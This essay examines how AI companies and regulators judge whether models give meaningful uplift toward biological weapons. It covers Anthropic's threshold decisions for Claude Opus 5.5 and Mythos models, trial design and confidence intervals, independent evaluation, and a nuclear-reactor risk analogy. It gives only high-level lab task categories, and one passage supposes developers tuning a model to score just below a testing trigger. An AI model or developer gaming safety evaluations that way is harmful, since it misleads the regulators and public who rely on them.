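This is a good rule for a few months of uncertainty but incomplete as a permanent one. No experiment can rule out every amount of uplift, because the confidence interval around any result has some width. Unless a company states how much uplift it wants to exclude and how sure it needs to be, no trial can satisfy it, and the precaution will stay in place indefinitely.

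A company that adds protections because it can't rule out a danger also has less reason to keep investigating. Anthropic writes that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. That makes sense for a company with limited staff. But scientists whose questions are blocked want to know whether the blocks are necessary, and governments need to know whether the danger is real because open-weight models come without those protections.

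### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, for known weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, for novel weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

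In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons. Its main evidence is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the company's tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

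So the reasons are in the earlier model's assessment. On known weapons, Anthropic said it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes, but that Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than models it had already "conservatively treated" as passing. Each model's rating is based on the previous model's. The rating may well be right, but it comes from a series of precautionary decisions rather than a trial that demonstrated the danger.

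For novel weapons, the company relied mostly on human judgement. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The company concluded that the model was weak at producing new ideas, poor at judging how certain it should be, and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch.

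In one exercise, however, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which is fairly close to what the higher threshold describes.

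Even so, the exercise isn't strong evidence that Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold. The task was defensive, nobody carried out the plans, and no comparison team worked without the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they could not have finished without it, but people are often poor judges of that. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable, though another company could have reached a different one from the same results.

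The same difficulty came up in November 2026 with a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing its users' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it, and nobody outside the company can tell whether 30 days would have been enough.

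The wording of the threshold has also changed. It once referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' documents. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. It is more specific, which is an improvement, and the record contains no sign that Anthropic changed it to let a particular model pass. But a company that can rewrite its threshold while its models approach it will always have trouble proving that it had no such motive.

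### What the law requires

Governments have so far left these choices largely to developers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists human uplift studies as one suitable method, alongside benchmarks, question sets and attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour, but doesn't require them. A company that runs an uplift study can do so without any laboratory work.

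The code asks developers to define measurable levels of risk in advance, leave a safety margin, and usually bring in independent evaluators. These are some of the things a good standard needs, but each developer still picks its own levels and decides which evidence is enough.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The risks it covers include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not count information that people could already get in much the same form from other public sources. Lawmakers therefore had something like uplift in mind, but they did not specify how companies should measure it.

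New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Neither state requires a laboratory trial or specifies what result would be reassuring.

There are good reasons for this restraint, since a law that named a particular trial could be out of date within a year and lawmakers know less about the tests than developers do. But companies may benefit from being vague under these rules. A company that promises to act on "significant" help can argue about what the word means, whereas a breach would be obvious if it had promised to act on a rise of 10 percentage points. Regulators could correct this without requiring any trial, by asking each company to state its numbers before it sees the results.

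### The threat, the people and the size of the effect

Different threats need different standards of evidence. OpenAI's High rating is about novices, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons mentions people with science degrees, and its threshold for novel weapons is about well-funded teams. A trial of beginners can inform the first two but provides very little evidence about the third.

For attacks by individuals and very small groups, Righetti's GovAI model supports starting with science graduates. He assumes there are about 20 million of them, compared with 150,000 people who have a PhD in laboratory biology. If the share able to make a virus rose by 10 percentage points in both groups, another 2 million graduates and 15,000 people with PhDs could make one. He also assumes that, with AI's help, a person with a PhD is five times as likely as a graduate to try. Even so, the graduates would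 make more than 25 times as many extra attempts, before subtracting any that the authorities stop.

That calculation depends on guesses about intent, and it doesn't apply to states or organised groups. A government worried about expert teams would need a separate standard and trial, because developers' current planning studies don't test whether the plans work.

The standard should state the size of the effect as extra successes per hundred people, not as a ratio. Righetti's example in his METR essay is a rise of 15 percentage points. His GovAI report uses 10 points. It estimates that annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI also helped people write attack plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory, so a laboratory result alone would not justify the 1% figure.

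Righetti estimates the added harm at about $100 billion a year, which he says would meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. But the median answers from his 11 reviewers imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, or a little over $50 billion at the same value per life. The same trial result could reach a $100 billion threshold or fall almost half short of it, depending on which estimate an official accepts. Research can narrow that gap a little, but someone with public authority will have to choose the number.

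The limit officials choose can determine whether a trial counts as reassuring. The upper end of the Active Site trial's 95% interval was about seven extra successes per hundred people. With a limit of 10 or 15 percentage points set beforehand, the trial would have counted as reassuring about mid-2025 models. It would have narrowly failed to do so if the limit had been 6.6 points, which would mean a doubling of the internet group's success rate.

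### When a null result counts and when it expires

A null result from a weak trial offers little reassurance, so a standard needs to exclude it. Officials could require a minimum statistical power. They could also require the whole 95% interval for uplift to lie below the chosen limit, so that a trial meets the standard only if it shows that any uplift is probably smaller than the amount they fear.

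The interval rule is stricter than requiring only a result that isn't statistically significant. It also gives the people running the trial a reason to recruit enough participants, because a small trial produces a wide interval. If AI truly made no difference, a trial of Active Site's size would have about a 70% chance of excluding a 10-point rise, and a trial with 200 people in each group would have about a 98% chance.

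A reassuring result also has to expire, for example when a new model scores much higher on agreed benchmarks than the models tested. That trigger isn't enough on its own, because a benchmark stops being useful for this purpose once models get nearly everything right. Righetti also points out in his METR essay that other companies may take months to build tools that make an existing model more useful. The same model could therefore help novices more in its second year than in its first, even if its score doesn't change.

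A calendar date covers both problems, but it has to allow for slow publication. If Active Site's result had been valid for a year after the last laboratory session, it would have expired on 22 August 2026, about six months after most people first saw it.

Officials also need a default for periods when they have no valid trial result. Narrow safeguards are a reasonable default for a model that a company runs on its own computers. An open-weight model needs a stricter default because its release is permanent. Officials could let a developer publish the weights if the model scores no higher than models that have passed a trial, and make the developer wait if the model scores much higher.

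This default would burden small developers most, because they may be unable to pay for their own trials. Benchmark scores are also a doubtful basis for such a serious restriction, since nobody has shown that they predict laboratory results. But they are the only evidence likely to exist when a developer wants to publish, and a developer that disagrees with the restriction could ask for its model to be included in the next trial.

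### Money, independence and secrecy

A compulsory fee on AI companies would be a safer way to pay for trials than the pooled contributions Righetti suggests in his METR essay, because a company could stop making voluntary contributions after a result it disliked. At Active Site's cost per participant, a trial with 400 people would cost at most about $5 million. If five large developers split the cost of two such trials a year, each would pay about $2 million a year.

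The researchers also need independence in their daily work. METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, which covered AI research rather than biology, is an example of how much independence outside testers have now. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement and wrote a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms, and declining payment removes one conflict of interest. But a developer that can edit a summary can soften it, even if the testers approve the final version.

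Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators, and Frontier Design also organised the crop disease exercise for the earlier model. Developers deserve credit for inviting outside evaluators, but testers who depend on an invitation may hesitate to be harsh, and a company could stop inviting them. A government could remove that pressure by requiring developers to give an approved team a version of the model without safeguards. The developer could check the team's draft report for factual errors and security problems and publish its own reply, but it would have no right to change the text.

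It would also help to separate the people who run the trial from those who apply the standard. Researchers who spend a year on an experiment want it to matter, and they may be tempted to describe an unclear result as clear. They could report the numbers to a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which would then apply a rule published in advance.

The public needs to know who took part, how many succeeded in each group, how uncertain the estimates are, and which models people used. The participants' conversations with models that had no safeguards should stay private, as should any detailed account of which mistakes the models helped them correct. But a few approved researchers should be able to read the conversations under supervision, because SecureBio and RAND learned a great deal from those in the Active Site trial.

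Secrecy can also hide weak reasoning. The public can read only a redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), although it has a section on what the company removes. California's law partly addresses this problem by requiring a company that removes material for security or commercial reasons to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. The same rule could apply to trials, with a deadline for the security review so that it cannot delay publication indefinitely.

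### One standard with the numbers filled in

The example below is invented. It covers a single threat and uses Righetti's 10-point figure.

| Part of the standard | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | One person or a very small group making a known virus |
| Participants | 400 adults with science degrees and almost no laboratory experience, half with AI and the internet and half with the internet only |
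| Tasks | Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus within eight weeks |
| Models | The strongest hosted and open-weight models, without safeguards |
| Finding of danger | A statistically significant rise in completion of all the tasks, with a best estimate of at least 10 percentage points |
| Reassuring finding | A 95% interval that lies entirely below 10 points |
| Default without a valid result | Narrow safeguards on hosted models; no release of open-weight models that score well above the last models to pass |
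| Expiry | One year after the laboratory work, or sooner if a model scores well above those in the trial |
| Payment | A compulsory fee on large developers |
| Control | An independent team runs the trial and a government institute applies the standard |
| Publication | Officials see the results within a week and the public within 60 days, without conversations or technical details |

With 200 people in each group, the trial would have about an 88% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 16.6%. If the trial found danger, developers would have to keep the narrow safeguards and check who could use the model for advanced virology. Developers of equally capable open-weight models would have to withhold the weights. If the result was reassuring, hosted models could drop the safeguards that exist only because of this threat, and developers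 could publish open-weight models with similar scores.

The next table applies the standard to three possible results.

| Successes with internet only | Successes with AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 1.0 (−4.0 to 6.0) | Reassuring |
| 13 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 5.5 (−0.2 to 11.2) | Inconclusive, so the default stays |
| 13 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 11.5 (5.2 to 17.8) | Danger |

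Under this standard, the second result would not count as reassurance, because AI might have added more than 11 successes per hundred people. Many people would still call it a null result because the interval includes zero. If AI added exactly 10 successes per hundred, a trial of this size would indicate danger only about half the time, but it would give false reassurance only about 2.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the result would be inconclusive and the default safeguards would stay in place.

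### What each side would say about it

People who want experiments first would probably object to the default because it restricts models before anyone has shown a danger, and inconclusive results would prolong the restriction. If AI truly added five points, half the limit, the trial would produce a reassuring result only about 41% of the time. They could also argue that a 10-point rise in a stocked and supervised laboratory would be much smaller in an attacker's garage, where nobody has prepared the equipment.

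Officials could answer the first objection by combining trials. If two trials each produced the second result in the table, the combined interval would run from 1.5 to 9.5 points. That would count as reassuring under the standard, even though it would also be good evidence that AI helps. The combined figure would describe an average of older and newer models, so officials should combine trials only when the two sets of models have similar scores.

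Opponents of waiting would find that outcome alarming. Among the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model, a rise of even five percentage points would mean a million more people able to do the laboratory work. Opponents would want a lower limit, but excluding a five-point rise would require a much larger trial. Even if AI made no difference, a trial with 200 people in each group would exclude a rise of that size only about half the time.

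They would also complain that the example ignores trained scientists, who appeared in the cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic disclosed. This criticism is fair if a government uses only this standard. Safeguards against expert misuse would have to stay in place even after a trial of novices had reassuring results, so the trial might let models answer fewer additional biology questions than scientists hoped. It would be more useful for decisions about models and questions that matter mainly to beginners.

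This camp also worries that a developer could train a model to score just below the level that triggers a new trial. Secret test questions would make this harder, as would letting the government institute order a trial early when it had other reasons for concern.

The objection to the default is easier to answer than the objection to the limit. Review dates, combined trials and narrow safeguards all reduce the burden of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Better methods can't settle whether officials should tolerate five points or 10, but officials would still be better off arguing about that number before a trial, when nobody knows which answer will suit their side.

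### What a reactor study foresaw in 1975

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem in the early 1970s. No accident at an American power reactor had killed members of the public, so the record gave little idea of how often one might happen. The government asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a team that would estimate the risk. In 1975 the team published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400.

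The team worked out chains of failures that could end in a melted reactor core. It estimated the chance of each failure from equipment records and expert judgement, then combined the estimates to get about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Righetti's model of bioterrorism is broadly similar, although he has far less data for most of his inputs.

The study's most useful finding was that small leaks and ordinary disturbances, made worse by faulty equipment and human error, contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe. Safety rules had concentrated on the large break. In March 1979, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a valve sticking open. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had studied two other reactors and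 did not predict this exact accident, but it had identified the kind of accident that regulators were neglecting.

The study's numbers were less successful. Its summary compared the risk of death from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites, which made the estimate seem much more certain than it was. In 1978 an independent group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the risk estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall figure reliable.

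The accident did not settle the question either. By then, American power reactors had operated for a combined 400 years, roughly. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, the chance of at least one in that time would have been about 2%. At the upper end of the study's range, about one per 3,300 years, the chance would have been about 11%. A single accident makes the higher rate more plausible but cannot establish the true rate, and a single bioterrorist attack would be similarly hard to interpret.

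Officials who set a standard for AI can borrow the method, but they should publish the range along with the central estimate, as Righetti does, especially in the summary that ministers will read. They should also ask independent reviewers to examine the estimate before anyone relies on it. The Lewis group reported three years after the study came out, when the study's comparison with meteorites was already well known.

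Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations because it saw no reliable way to estimate how often people would attempt it, and the Lewis group agreed. Bioterrorism is always deliberate, so the frequency of attempts, which the reactor experts declined to estimate, is central to its risk. That is a good reason to base the trigger on what people can do with AI, which a trial can measure, and to leave the number of likely attackers as an open judgement that officials must defend in public.
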